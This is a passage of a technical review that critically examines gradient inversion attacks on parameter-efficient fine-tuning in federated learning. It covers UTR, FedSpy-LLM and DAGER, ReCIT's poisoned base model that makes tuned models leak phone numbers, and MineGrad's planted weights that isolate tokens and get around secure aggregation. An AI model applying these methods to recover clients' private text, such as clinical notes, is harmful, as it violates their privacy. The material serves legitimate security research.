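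The third step is close to DAGER's second-layer check. The grammar and meaning filters save computation, since a bag of several hundred words allows far too many sentences to test them all. They could also throw out genuine text, such as a clinician's shorthand or a list of drug names. UTR scored close to 100 on CoLA even though linguists deliberately included unacceptable sentences in it, so the filters must have let most of those sentences through.

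The search order for BERT is unclear. The published algorithm runs the subspace check after every added word, which should reject correct beginnings in an encoder, where every vector depends on the complete sentence. Chen and colleagues write that BERT allows them to reconstruct the complete text in a single step. That would avoid the false rejections but bring back the very large number of candidate sentences that limited DAGER on encoders.

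### The capacity bound and the results

Each neuron contributes one ratio, so the subspace cannot have more dimensions than the adapter has neurons. Chen and colleagues conclude that UTR can recover at most as many tokens as there are neurons in the bottleneck. A repeated word has the same embedding each time, so for the bag of words the limit applies to distinct tokens, although repeats count somewhat toward it in models that add position vectors. In their 1,280 trials on CoLA, with batches of 1 to 256 sentences, the number of tokens the gradient could capture stayed slightly below the number of neurons.

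The main experiments used a reduction factor of 2, which makes the bottleneck half as wide as the model's hidden vectors. With BERT and no noise or pruning, UTR scored 100 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 at every batch size tested, from one to eight, on CoLA, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, another set of film-review sentences. For the two larger models, the table lists selected ROUGE-1 scores alongside the approximate number of words in a batch (batch size times the dataset's average text length).

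| Model and bottleneck width | Dataset | Batch size | Words in the batch | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, 640 | CoLA | 128 | 986 | 100 |
| GPT2-Large, 640 | SST-2 | 32 | 612 | 100 |
| GPT2-Large, 640 | SST-2 | 64 | 1,225 | 0 |
| GPT2-Large, 640 | Rotten Tomatoes | 32 | 672 | 100 |
| GPT2-Large, 640 | Rotten Tomatoes | 64 | 1,343 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1,792 | SST-2 | 128 | 2,450 | 100 |
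| Qwen2.5-7B, 1,792 | Rotten Tomatoes | 128 | 2,687 | 100 |

The comparison with older attacks is less informative than it looks. Chen and colleagues report zeros for DAGER on Qwen, but these reflect missing input, since they explain that DAGER needs gradients from attention layers, which are frozen in their setup. Nobody had adapted DAGER's span check to the adapter's own weights, where it would apply directly. The scores Chen and colleagues list for LAMP, and for DAGER on BERT, are identical to the full-gradient results in *DAGER*, except that LAMP's scores for BERT and GPT-2 are swapped. They also say that DAGER's code is not public, although the DAGER paper links to it.

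UTR takes fairly little compute. On CoLA with GPT-2 and a batch size of 64, it took 900 seconds of GPU time, compared with about 54,000 for FILM. Chen and colleagues also report a time of 6,125 seconds for GPT-2 on Rotten Tomatoes with a batch size of 128. In their main results, GPT2-Large has a score of zero on the same dataset and batch size.

### Why GPT2-Large falls from 100 to 0

Chen and colleagues suggest that one-directional attention, the kind decoders use, makes long texts in large batches harder to reconstruct. But elsewhere in the paper they suggest that it may increase leakage.

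Attention direction cannot explain why the attack succeeds on Qwen but fails on GPT2-Large, because Qwen2.5-7B is also one-directional. Chen and colleagues list it as bidirectional with a hidden width of 4,096, but a configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face describes a model derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as causal (one-directional) with a width of 3,584. Half of that width is 1,792, nearly three times GPT2-Large's 640.

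The capacity bound fits the pattern much better. GPT2-Large would fail at 64 reviews if a little over half of the words in a batch were distinct, which seems plausible for unrelated film reviews. It would succeed with 128 CoLA sentences if fewer than 65% of their words were distinct. Qwen would have room for 128 Rotten Tomatoes reviews if that share were below 67%.

The bound also explains a score of exactly zero. Beyond the limit, even the true tokens fail the span check, as they do with LoRA, so the bag is empty and the published algorithm stops without returning any text.

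DAGER's results on full gradients are consistent with this. On Rotten Tomatoes, *DAGER* reports a ROUGE-1 of 100 for GPT2-Large with 32 reviews, 44.1 with 64 and zero with 128. Llama-2 7B, which is also one-directional but 4,096 wide, stayed near 100 throughout. Petrov and colleagues attribute the difference to width. Rerunning UTR on GPT2-Large with 64 reviews and a reduction factor of 1, which would double the bottleneck to 1,280, would test this directly. The published tests of other widths use batch sizes of at most 32.

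The bound does not explain UTR's scores on two large batches. In the second stage, every vector depends on the preceding words, so "the" in two different sentences usually gives two different vectors. Nearly every token, including repeats, should therefore count toward the limit for that check. By that count, 128 CoLA sentences are too many for GPT2-Large (986 words against 640 neurons), and 128 Rotten Tomatoes reviews are too many for Qwen (2,687 against 1,792). UTR nevertheless scored 100 on both. The hidden vectors may lie close to a smaller subspace, in which case a loose tolerance would accept them. Until someone replicates these scores, they are weaker evidence than the results for small batches.

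The tolerance, or maximum distance allowed, can affect how many sentences the attack restores. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1 and restored every sentence in batches of up to 16. With 32 sentences, they restored 93% at a tolerance of 0.01 and 73% at 0.0001. Kalikman and colleagues describe this kind of yes-or-no filtering as sensitive to small numerical errors, and a strict tolerance leaves less room for them.

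### How favourable the conditions were

UTR's first stage depends on an adapter directly after the embeddings. Chen and colleagues cite MAD-X, a framework for adapting models to new languages, as a system with one there. A client that trains only layer adapters never computes the gradient that reveals the bag of words. For a one-directional model, the server could still try the entire vocabulary at each position and rely on the layer adapter's check. However, it would have to test many more candidates, and the stricter limit on total tokens would apply from the start.

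The wide bottleneck helps the attacker at least as much. At a reduction factor of 2, the adapter's two matrices together have as many weights as a full d × d matrix, so the adapter saves no weights over training one such matrix. At a factor of 16, a GPT2-Large adapter would have 80 neurons, enough for about four average Rotten Tomatoes reviews if no word repeated. Chen and colleagues describe practical bottlenecks as much narrower than the number of tokens in a large batch, such as 512 neurons for thousands of tokens. If those tokens include more than 512 distinct ones, their bound rules out full recovery.

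Their measurements show a gentler decline. With a reduction factor of 2, the attack restored 95% of sentences at a batch size of 1 and 75% at a batch size of 32. With a factor of 8, it restored 80% and 68%. Making the bottleneck four times narrower reduced recovery by at most 15 percentage points. With a factor of 1, the widest bottleneck, the attack did slightly worse than with 2, which the bound does not predict. The 75% is also hard to reconcile with the ROUGE scores of 100 at the same factor and batch size, unless the two experiments used different models or data.

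Chen and colleagues ran only the first two Transformer layers of each model, partly because they had a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They argue that these layers already contain both adapters the attack needs. This argument is fair in exact arithmetic, since the form of the gradient does not depend on how many layers follow. In a complete 28-layer model, though, the error signals would pass through 26 more layers before reaching those adapters, which could change their size and rounding errors. The experiment therefore leaves open how well UTR works on the complete models that people fine-tune.

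Adapters can also leak their inputs when they replace ReLU with GELU, a smoother function common in language models. GELU lets some signal through for almost every input, so a gradient isolates a single input even more rarely, but each weight gradient is still a weighted sum of the inputs. Switching from ReLU to GELU lowered UTR's reconstruction by about 15%.

Chen and colleagues say that the attack would not directly apply to other PEFT methods. LoRA's matrices normally have no biases, so there is no ratio to compute, and there is usually no LoRA pair directly after the embeddings. The subspace check also works on LoRA, as DAGER's test showed, but typical LoRA ranks are far below the 640 and 1,792 neurons in these experiments.

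## Reconstruction when the text has more tokens than the adapter has ranks

At a rank of 8 or 16, two or three ordinary sentences contain more tokens than a LoRA matrix has columns, and even the true tokens then fail the span check. Meerza and colleagues' attack, FedSpy-LLM, instead searches for an input that reproduces the whole gradient. Another approach recovers only names and a few other telling words from the gradient, then extracts the remaining details from what the tuned model has memorized.

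### Different texts that fit the same gradient

In the four-word example, the text "fever cough rash" gave the gradient of A two columns, (3, 2, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1, −1). Now add two words to the vocabulary, chills = (1, 1, 0, 2) and nausea = (3, 0, 0, 1). Together with pain = (0, 1, 1, 0), they can produce both columns:

2 × pain + 0 × chills + 1 × nausea = (3, 2, 2, 1)

1 × pain − 1 × chills + 1 × nausea = (2, 0, 1, −1)

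So "pain chills nausea" fits the gradient exactly, although it shares no words with the private text. With the four columns from full fine-tuning, the server could normally rule out all three new words, because none of them lies in the space spanned by the true words.

The ambiguity is less severe for real text than in the toy example, which lets the error signals take any value. A real model computes them from the text, so the server can run "pain chills nausea" through the model and check whether the signals are (2, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 1). Real models are also much wider. Two 30-token texts with no token in common could give identical columns only if some combination of their 60 embeddings cancelled exactly, which is unlikely in 4,096 dimensions. The private text may well be the only one that fits, but the server can no longer find it one token at a time, and there are far too many combinations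 to try.

An attack that adjusts continuous vectors faces the full ambiguity because it has more unknowns than the gradient has numbers. At d = 4,096, the embeddings of 30 tokens contain 30 × 4,096 unknown numbers, while the gradient of A at rank 16 supplies only 16 × 4,096. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* that, under smoothness conditions, an update with fewer numbers than the batch's inputs always fits other, slightly different inputs too. Their proof treats inputs as continuous, so it does not cover an attacker who accepts only real tokens.

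### How FedSpy-LLM searches

In FedSpy-LLM, the attacker is a passive server, or an eavesdropper on the connection, that sees each client's gradient separately. Like DLG, TAG and LAMP, the attack adjusts dummy embeddings until the gradient they produce resembles the client's. For classification tasks, it first estimates the labels from the gradient of the model's last layer.

Meerza and colleagues changed how the attack compares the two gradients. For each layer, they take the cosine similarity, which compares the gradients' directions, and weight it by the size of the client's gradient in that layer, so layers with large gradients count for more. With full gradients from Llama-2 7B and four CoLA sentences, this measure gave a ROUGE-1 of 96.6, compared with 51.8 for the squared distance that DLG uses.

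Under PEFT, the attack minimises a sum of three terms:

L_rec + γ‖QQᵀx − x‖ + η‖P_N x‖²

L_rec measures the mismatch between the gradients, and x is a dummy embedding. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradient's columns, so QQᵀx is the point in the subspace closest to x. The middle term is therefore the distance that DAGER checks, used here as a penalty instead of a yes-or-no test. The last term penalises the part of x that lies in what Meerza and colleagues call the null space. They set γ to 0.35 and η to 0.2 after a grid search. They keep every entry of x within the range found in the embedding table, because the vectors otherwise tend to grow steadily during optimisation.

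Meerza and colleagues say the server needs to know only that the client uses PEFT, not which method. Gradient matching seems to require more, because the server can't compute a dummy gradient without knowing where the trained weights are. A server that hands out the adapters already knows this, but an eavesdropper might not.

### Whether the two penalties differ

Meerza and colleagues present the null-space penalty as their remedy for PEFT, but it appears to measure the same thing as the distance penalty. They describe the null space as the d − r dimensions outside the span of the gradient's columns. The part of x in those dimensions is x − QQᵀx, and its length is the distance in the middle term. If that distance is s, the two penalties add up to 0.35s + 0.2s². Both are zero for the same vectors, and the squared term only makes the total penalty grow faster as s increases.

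Their formula for P_N complicates this reading, because it uses the gradient's right singular vectors. For a gradient with d rows and r columns, those vectors have r entries, so they can't be multiplied by an embedding of d numbers. The formula works if the gradient is transposed, which is how PyTorch, the software they used, stores the gradient of a linear layer. The two penalties then coincide again. Their experiments compare different measures of gradient mismatch and test the attack with and without its ordering step, but they never remove the null-space penalty, so its separate contribution is unknown.

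Both penalties also push the reconstructed embeddings slightly away from their true values when there are more tokens than ranks. Meerza and colleagues state as a theorem that the input embeddings lie in the span of the gradient's columns whenever the gradient is rank-deficient, and they extend this to PEFT. "Fever cough rash" is a counterexample, since none of its three words' embeddings lies on the plane that the gradient's columns span. Reducing either penalty to zero would therefore move all three embeddings off their true values.

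A mild penalty can still help because true tokens tend to lie closer to the subspace than wrong ones, as in the toy example. Gradient matching can outweigh the penalty when the two point to different tokens, but it cannot override DAGER's fixed threshold.

### Putting the tokens in order

The search recovers the right words more reliably than their order. Meerza and colleagues therefore add an ordering step. It tries every recovered token in the first position, computes the gradient of each one-token text, and keeps the token whose gradient has the highest cosine similarity with the client's gradient. It then fills the remaining positions one at a time in the same way.

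The argument for this step treats the full gradient S as a sum of one gradient per token. If S_k is the sum for the first k tokens in the correct order, then

S_k · S = ‖S_k‖² + S_k · (S − S_k)

The squared length is never negative, but the other term can be negative if the gradients of the later tokens point away from those of the earlier ones. Meerza and colleagues assume that these gradients are not negatively correlated, and conclude that a correct beginning aligns well with the full gradient.

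The attack also needs a wrong beginning to align less well than the correct one. The only support for this in the proof is the claim that a misplaced token's gradient "typically" reduces the alignment. This is a second assumption about correlations, and the theorem's conclusion depends on it. The proof also considers a single text trained on next-word prediction, whereas a client's gradient usually mixes several texts. CoLA and Rotten Tomatoes are classification datasets, so the attacker must first convert the model to next-word prediction, and the attack then compares gradients of two different losses.

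The method nevertheless worked well on full gradients. With four CoLA sentences, ordering raised ROUGE-2 from 23.5 to 93.1 on Llama-2 7B and from 13.4 to 90.1 on BERT. ROUGE-1 stayed the same because ordering only rearranges words. Meerza and colleagues did not publish a before-and-after test for PEFT, where ordering has fewer correct words to work with and one early mistake can displace everything after it.

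### The same attacks with and without PEFT

Meerza and colleagues ran seven attacks on full gradients and on gradients from two PEFT methods designed for federated training, SLoRA and FedAdapter. SLoRA is a form of LoRA that gets its starting matrices from an initial stage of ordinary federated training. FedAdapter uses bottleneck adapters and adds deeper and larger ones as training proceeds. SLoRA's rank and FedAdapter's bottleneck width were both 32. The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for three of the attacks on batches of four CoLA sentences.

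| Model | Attack | Full gradients | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | FedSpy-LLM | 91.6 / 90.1 | 72.5 / 42.1 | 49.6 / 31.2 |
| BERT | DAGER | 90.3 / 85.6 | 61.2 / 24.2 | 39.1 / 15.8 |
| BERT | LAMP | 40.4 / 6.4 | 15.1 / 7.2 | 8.8 / 2.6 |
| GPT-2 | FedSpy-LLM | 94.3 / 91.2 | 61.9 / 40.3 | 45.7 / 33.3 |
| GPT-2 | DAGER | 100 / 100 | 58.2 / 34.2 | 45.3 / 31.8 |
| GPT-2 | LAMP | 36.4 / 5.7 | 13.6 / 6.5 | 7.9 / 2.3 |
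| Llama-2 7B | FedSpy-LLM | 96.6 / 93.1 | 55.7 / 36.3 | 41.1 / 30.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | DAGER | 100 / 100 | 48.7 / 31.2 | 38.1 / 24.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | LAMP | 25.8 / 4.0 | 9.7 / 4.6 | 5.7 / 1.6 |

Every attack in the table scored lower with PEFT. On Llama-2 7B, FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-1 fell by more than 40% under SLoRA and by more than half under FedAdapter, and its ROUGE-2 fell further. A ROUGE-2 of 36.3 means roughly a third of the word pairs were right, so the server would get sentence fragments but few complete sentences.

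FedSpy-LLM modestly outperformed DAGER on the two decoders. It led by seven ROUGE-1 points on Llama-2 7B under SLoRA and by less than half a point on GPT-2 under FedAdapter. Its lead was larger on BERT, where DAGER has to test complete sentences.

Meerza and colleagues kept the batch size at four because the older attacks recovered nothing meaningful from the PEFT gradients of larger batches. FedSpy-LLM's results for batches of up to 128 all come from full gradients.

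FedSpy-LLM also attacked models trained on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. With GPT-2 and four notes, it scored 88.1 on ROUGE-1 with full gradients, 66.1 under SLoRA and 54.1 under FedAdapter, and the corresponding ROUGE-2 scores were 81.8, 62.7 and 46.7. With BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, the corresponding ROUGE-1 scores were 66.9, 53.6 and 40.1. Two-thirds of the words in a clinical note could easily include a diagnosis. In one sample reconstruction, the attack recovered the newborn's hospital unit and the words "term male infant" but garbled "sepsis". The paper doesn't name a PEFT method for that sample.

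On GPT-2 under SLoRA, FedSpy-LLM recovered Rotten Tomatoes reviews better than CoLA sentences, with ROUGE-1 scores of 73.1 and 61.9 respectively. If the adapter's rank limited recovery, the reviews should have been much harder to recover, because four of them have about 84 words in total, while four CoLA sentences have about 31, close to SLoRA's rank of 32.

The losses on the other two datasets are also very uniform. For BERT and GPT-2 on Rotten Tomatoes and MIMIC-III, ROUGE-1 under SLoRA was 80% of the full-gradient score in three cases and 75% in the fourth. Under FedAdapter, it was 60% or 61% in all four. Differences in text length and matrix width would have to offset each other closely to give such constant ratios. The comparison supports the broad finding that PEFT reduces leakage without stopping it, but the exact percentages need replication, preferably in a study that reports the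 number of tokens in each batch.

### ReCIT: a few words from the gradient, the rest from memory

Xie, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *ReCIT* that the most valuable part of a private text is often a short string, such as a phone number, that gradient attacks tend to miss. In their example, someone called Juliana sends a message asking about yoga lessons and leaves her number. ReCIT recovers "Juliana" and "phone" from the gradient, then gets the tuned model to generate the number.

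The attacker must control the base model before fine-tuning, so it is a malicious server or a malicious publisher of models. It leaves the architecture unchanged and does not interfere with the client's training. The attack has five steps:

1. Train the base model on invented messages that contain personal details. Each ends with a "Personal Note" between special markers, which states plainly whose phone number, address or other detail the message contains. Some samples mix these messages with ordinary text and end with a summary of whose details appear.
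2. Let the client fine-tune the model with PEFT and return its gradient or update.
3. Run the span check on a list of about 8,000 tokens: 6,000 names, 200 topic words such as "phone" and "email", and about 2,000 common keywords.
4. Pair names with topic words, assuming one private record for each topic word found, and have OpenAI's GPT-4o write a likely opening sentence from them.
5. Give this opening to the client's tuned model, which may continue with a Personal Note containing the real detail.

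The short list saves time, since some models have vocabularies of more than 250,000 tokens, and fewer wrong tokens can pass by accident. But the attacker can't find a name outside the list. The digits of the phone number don't have to pass a span check, so the adapter's rank directly limits only how well the attacker can find the name and the topic, not the digits.

The last step needs the client's own tuned model, which the server can build by applying the client's update to the base model. Many local training steps before each update should help with this step because they give the model more chances to memorise the number, but they also add tokens to the update and make the span check harder. Xie and colleagues report recovering up to ten times as many personal details as earlier attacks.

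### The re-test by tuning method and batch size

Zhang and colleagues later tested ReCIT on full fine-tuning and three PEFT methods, using the Enron emails, the PersonaChat dialogues and the SQuAD v2 reading-comprehension questions. LoRA used rank 64. Offsite-Tuning trains a few of the model's original layers, such as the first two and the last two, and freezes the others. The table gives the percentage of private records whose personal details the attack recovered, at batch sizes of 2, 16 and 128.

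| Tuning method | Enron emails | PersonaChat | SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 54.5 / 41.2 / 30.1 | 49.6 / 35.8 / 27.4 | 47.2 / 33.8 / 23.5 |
| LoRA | 48.3 / 35.9 / 29.4 | 44.2 / 33.9 / 26.6 | 45.7 / 33.2 / 25.2 |
| FedAdapter | 39.1 / 26.7 / 14.9 | 32.0 / 18.4 / 8.4 | 28.4 / 17.9 / 7.3 |
| Offsite-Tuning | 51.7 / 40.8 / 28.4 | 46.4 / 33.6 / 25.7 | 47.0 / 30.7 / 22.2 |

LoRA gave little protection. It lowered the recovery rate by at most about six points, and at a batch size of 128 on SQuAD v2 the attack did slightly better against LoRA than against full fine-tuning. FedAdapter gave more protection, with recovery rates at a batch size of 128 that were 31% to 49% of those for full fine-tuning.

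FedAdapter's advantage probably comes partly from weaker learning. Its accuracy on the Enron task at that batch size was 70.3%, compared with 75.4% for full fine-tuning and 74.7% for LoRA. Zhang and colleagues also ran Phish, an attack that prompts the tuned model without using gradients. It recovered 10.9% of the Enron details after full fine-tuning, 7.5% after LoRA and 4.6% after FedAdapter, so the FedAdapter model seems to have memorised less.

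Phish recovered about the same share at every batch size, while ReCIT's recovery rate fell steadily as batches grew. Larger batches therefore seem to interfere with the step that extracts names and topics from the gradient much more than with the model's memory.

It is unclear how that step works on large batches under LoRA. A batch of 128 emails must contain far more than 64 tokens, so true tokens should fail the span check. ReCIT also makes its tolerance stricter as batches grow, from 0.00001 at 16 texts or fewer to 0.0000001 above 64. This makes sense for full fine-tuning, where too many wrong tokens pass, but under LoRA it should reject even more of the true ones. Xie and colleagues give the limit as d tokens and apply their theorem to LoRA without replacing d by r. The step may still work because the poisoned model outputs its notes even when given openings that are only roughly right.

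Zhang and colleagues' figures also need some caution. Their rate for LoRA on SQuAD v2 with a batch size of 16 is 33.2% in one table and 29.4% in another, although task performance is the same in both. Several of their DAGER scores on full gradients match the originals to the decimal, including 44.1 for GPT2-Large with 64 reviews. Freshly sampled batches are unlikely to agree that closely, so some of the tables may repeat earlier measurements, and the ReCIT figures may not be fully independent of the original work.

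### Why papers disagree about DAGER

Published reconstruction scores for DAGER under PEFT range from zero to nearly perfect. Much of the difference comes from the inputs the attack was given. DAGER takes the gradients of the query weights in the first two attention layers. Under LoRA, it can use the gradients of the A matrices for those weights instead.

| Source | What the client trained | What DAGER received | Implementation | ROUGE-1 |
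|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | LoRA, rank 256 | Gradients of A | The original | 94.8 on four reviews |
| Meerza and colleagues | SLoRA, rank 32 | Attention-layer gradients | Not specified | 48.7 to 61.2 on four CoLA sentences |
| Meerza and colleagues | FedAdapter, width 32 | Not specified | Not specified | 38.1 to 45.3 on four CoLA sentences |
| Chen and colleagues | Adapters between layers | No attention gradients on Qwen | Their own, from the published description | 0 on Qwen |

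DAGER scored zero on Qwen only because the query gradients were missing. GPT2-Large had the same frozen layers, so DAGER should have scored zero there too. With eight texts, however, Chen and colleagues report 88.2 on CoLA, 18.5 on SST-2 and 20.4 on Rotten Tomatoes, all well below the 100 that DAGER reached on the smaller GPT-2 with full gradients. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of the attack, so errors in it could account for some of the gap.

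DAGER may struggle on Qwen models even when it has the right gradients. Zhang and colleagues, who don't mention a PEFT method, found that on Qwen3-1.7B, 92.3% of the true tokens passed the first-layer check for one SST-2 sentence, but only 1.1% passed for eight. Eight such sentences have about 150 words in total, far fewer than the model's width, so the limit on tokens can't be the reason. More likely, the check's tolerance is too strict for the model's numerical precision, as in Kalikman and colleagues' test with rounded gradients.

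The partial scores under SLoRA are easier to reconcile with the original test. Batches of four CoLA sentences average about 31 words, so some would fit within a rank of 32 and others would not. An attack that works only within the limit would then get a middling average. This does not explain the 58.3 that Meerza and colleagues report for DAGER on GPT-2 with four Rotten Tomatoes reviews, because most of those batches should be well over the limit. Pooling the gradients for the query, key and value matrices would give 96 columns and could explain the score, but Meerza and colleagues describe only the query matrix.

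For FedAdapter, Meerza and colleagues write that PEFT still exposes gradients from attention layers. This is true of LoRA when it is applied to those layers. But a client that trains only bottleneck adapters computes gradients only for the adapters, so DAGER must have used those instead, most likely the gradients of the matrix that narrows the input. The paper lists the tolerances used for DAGER but not whose code was run or how it was adapted. Running the public DAGER code on gradients of A at several ranks, and recording the number of tokens in each batch, would show how much of the disagreement comes from rank and how much from the implementations.

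## A malicious server that poisons the base model to read LoRA gradients

Each column of the LoRA gradient ∂L/∂A = XᵀGBᵀ is a weighted sum of the input vectors. A passive server chooses neither the vectors nor their weights, but a malicious server that supplies the base model can influence both. The frozen layers determine the vectors that reach a LoRA pair and shape the error signals used to compute the weights. A server can design these layers so that each column consists almost entirely of one token's vector.

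Freezing the base model helps this attacker. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that several steps of local training overwrite a malicious server's changes to a model, because the client trains it towards a different goal. Their argument assumes that the changed weights are trainable. Under PEFT the client never updates the base model, so the server's changes to it stay in place.

### From data traps to poisoned adapters

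Malicious servers could recover text from full fine-tuning before anyone attacked PEFT this way. In *Decepticons*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) reprogrammed a Transformer's weights so that clients' updates exposed their text. The attacker in *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) needs less access. It tampers with a pretrained model once, before the victim downloads it, and later reads training text from the fine-tuned weights without seeing any gradients.

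The captured text therefore has to survive thousands of later training steps. Feng and Tramèr solve this with a "data trap", a neuron that works only once. As in a bottleneck adapter, the neuron computes z = x · w + b and is active only if z is positive. The attacker sets w and b so that few inputs activate it. Suppose an input x̂ does, with an error signal δ. A training step with learning rate η subtracts ηδx̂ from w and ηδ from b, so a later input x gives

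new z = old z − ηδ(x̂ · x + 1)

The attacker scales the inputs so that the bracket is positive. If δ is positive and large enough, z is then negative for every later input, so the neuron never activates again and its weights stop changing. Dividing the total change in w by the total change in b gives x̂.

To get a suitable δ, the attacker connects the neuron to the model's output through a very large weight. The model then assigns an essentially random label to any input that activates the neuron. With C classes, this label is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, and a wrong label gives δ the right sign.

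Feng and Tramèr tested the traps on BERT with TREC-50, a collection of short questions sorted by type. They recovered some questions almost perfectly, including "how is easter sunday's date determined?" The traps take up part of the model and reduce its accuracy. The published results come only from runs in which normal performance did not collapse. The victim trained all of the model's weights, and Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work.

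A year later, *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to bottleneck adapters. Its attack, PEFTLeak, targets vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like tokens. The frozen layers can no longer store anything, so the server makes them pass each patch almost unchanged to the adapters. Each adapter neuron responds to patches from one position. Neurons for the same position have the same weights but different biases, so a patch may activate one neuron and not the next. Subtracting the two neurons' gradients then isolates the patch.

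With 64 neurons per adapter and a batch of 32 small images, PEFTLeak recovered 110 of 128 patches. With eight neurons, it recovered only one patch of a sample image in one round of training. But the server can change the adapters every round, and PEFTLeak recovered the whole image in five rounds. The PEFTLeak paper reports no experiments on text.

Both attacks depend on a nonlinear function that stops most inputs from activating a given neuron. LoRA normally has no such function, so every token contributes to every column of the gradient. It also normally has no biases for the server to stagger.

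### How MineGrad singles out a position

In MineGrad, a 2026 attack from the same group, every token contributes to every column, but one token has a far larger weight. Sami and colleagues swap the letters of the two LoRA matrices, but here A still multiplies the input. The server sets A to zero and gives B a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere.

Reversing LoRA's usual initialization gives A a nonzero gradient from the first step, while the product AB is still zero and does not alter the tokens passing through the model. The planted B also simplifies A's gradient, XᵀGBᵀ. If a row of B has its 1 at coordinate q, the matching column of the gradient is a sum of the tokens, each weighted only by its error signal at coordinate q.

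The server then needs this error signal to be large for one position and tiny for all others. It prepares the base model and the classification layer as follows:

1. It replaces the position vectors. Position p gets +100 at coordinate 2p + 1 and −100 at coordinate 2p + 2, plus marks of ±3 in the other attention heads. Word embeddings typically lie between −1 and 1, so the large marks dominate.
2. In every block except the last, it sets the attention weights so that each token attends only to itself. It sets the output projection and the feed-forward layer to zero. The residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, then carry each token forward nearly unchanged.
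3. In the last block, it makes attention uniform, which adds the average of all tokens to the class token, a marker whose final vector the model uses for classification.
4. In the classification layer, it connects coordinate 2p + 1 of each targeted position to one class, with a weight of 100.

The prediction now depends on coordinate 2p + 1, while the planted B reads the error signal at coordinate 2p + 2. LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, links the two. A change at coordinate 2p + 2 alters the standard deviation, which rescales coordinate 2p + 1. The size of this effect is proportional to the product of the two coordinates.

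Suppose the text is "fever cough" and the server targets position 1, whose marks are at coordinates 3 and 4. The table shows example values after the model adds the word and position vectors.

| Token | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token, position 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| fever, position 1 | 100.2 | −99.6 | −9,980 |
| cough, position 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.08 |

The column for position 1 is therefore almost entirely a multiple of the vector for "fever". LayerNorm's other effects let in a little more of each token, which Sami and colleagues treat as negligible. The server rescales the column, subtracts the position vector it planted and looks up the closest word embedding. Another column, aimed at coordinates 5 and 6, gives "cough". Each column belongs to a known position, so the server recovers the words in order without a beam search or a language model.

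The attack fails for a text that belongs to the class the server connected. The poisoned model predicts this class with near certainty, so the error and therefore the gradient are close to zero. The server can connect a different class in the next round.

### How many positions the server can read

Each LoRA pair yields at most r positions, one for each column of A's gradient. DAGER's span check is also limited to r tokens and fails on longer text, but MineGrad can read r positions from one block and r different ones from the next, because every block receives nearly the same vectors. Since MineGrad reserves the last block for averaging, a 12-block model with rank 8 exposes up to 11 × 8 = 88 positions if the server uses the LoRA pair on one projection in each block. The attack works on the value and output projections.

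The published position marks may not be enough for 88 positions. Each position takes two coordinates in every attention head, and the heads in BERT and RoBERTa have 64 coordinates, so only 32 positions, including the class token's, can have separate marks in every head. To read more positions cleanly, a server would probably need a denser set of marks, such as overlapping patterns that are still easy to tell apart.

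Sami and colleagues tested the attack on the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They used 100 texts from each of five classification datasets: Yahoo Answers, Yelp reviews, AG's News, DBPedia and TREC. The texts were 16 tokens long and the rank was 4, so the server needed four blocks. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L and with BLEU, a translation metric based on matching runs of up to four words. BERT-base and both RoBERTa models scored 98 to 100 on BLEU and 100 on ROUGE-L. BERT-large scored lower, at 73 to 82 on BLEU and 91 to 94 on ROUGE-L. On GPT-2, the attack recovered over 99% of tokens.

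A lower LoRA rank reduces what the server can read from one block, but the server can compensate by using more blocks. At rank 2, several blocks together gave the same scores as one block at rank 16. Lowering the rank is therefore a weak protection against this attacker unless the client also puts LoRA in only a few blocks.

Recovery was worse on longer texts, falling to about 80% of tokens on RoBERTa-base at 32 tokens, with a ROUGE-L of 78 and a BLEU of 45. BLEU falls so far because one wrong token spoils several runs of tokens. If each token is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of four-token runs are fully right. Part of the decline may occur because the small contributions from other tokens add up as a text grows. The server can counter the decline by replacing the base model's word embeddings with vectors that lie further apart, which improved recovery on all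 four models.

The Adam optimiser, which defeats a direct span check, hinders this attack less. Each column represents a single token, so the signs that remain after Adam's first step are enough to find the closest embedding, and recovery of 16-token texts stayed at 100%. That result covers only one step, and further steps would change A and B, so the LoRA pairs would start to disturb the tokens passing through. Dropout in the attention layers, a common guard against overfitting, weakens the attack, which recovered 92% to 95% of tokens at a dropout rate of 10% and about 60% at a rate of 40%.

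Secure aggregation did not stop the attack either. The server sends the planted matrices to its target and all-zero LoRA matrices to everyone else. If A and B are both zero, their gradients are too, so the sum of all updates is the target's update. Recovery was the same with 25 clients as with 100. This trick requires sending different models to different clients, which *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) describes as easy to prevent.

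### What happens in a batch

When a batch contains several texts, each column gives the average embedding of the words at one position across the texts. To separate the words, the server plants random word embeddings that are nearly perpendicular to one another. It then takes the dot product of the average with every embedding in the vocabulary. For a batch of M texts, the expected result is 1/(3M) if the word is present and zero if it is absent, so the server keeps the M highest-scoring words.

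Random variation in the scores makes this test less reliable as the batch grows. The scores of absent words scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/(3√(Md)), so a present word's score is on average √(d/M) standard deviations from zero. The table compares this gap, for d = 768, with the share of tokens that Sami and colleagues recovered across the five datasets.

| Batch size | Gap in standard deviations | Tokens recovered |
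|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.8 | 97.8% to 99.8% |
| 16 | 6.9 | 85.8% to 91.1% |
| 32 | 4.9 | 60.2% to 66.3% |
| 64 | 3.5 | 41.6% to 52.2% |

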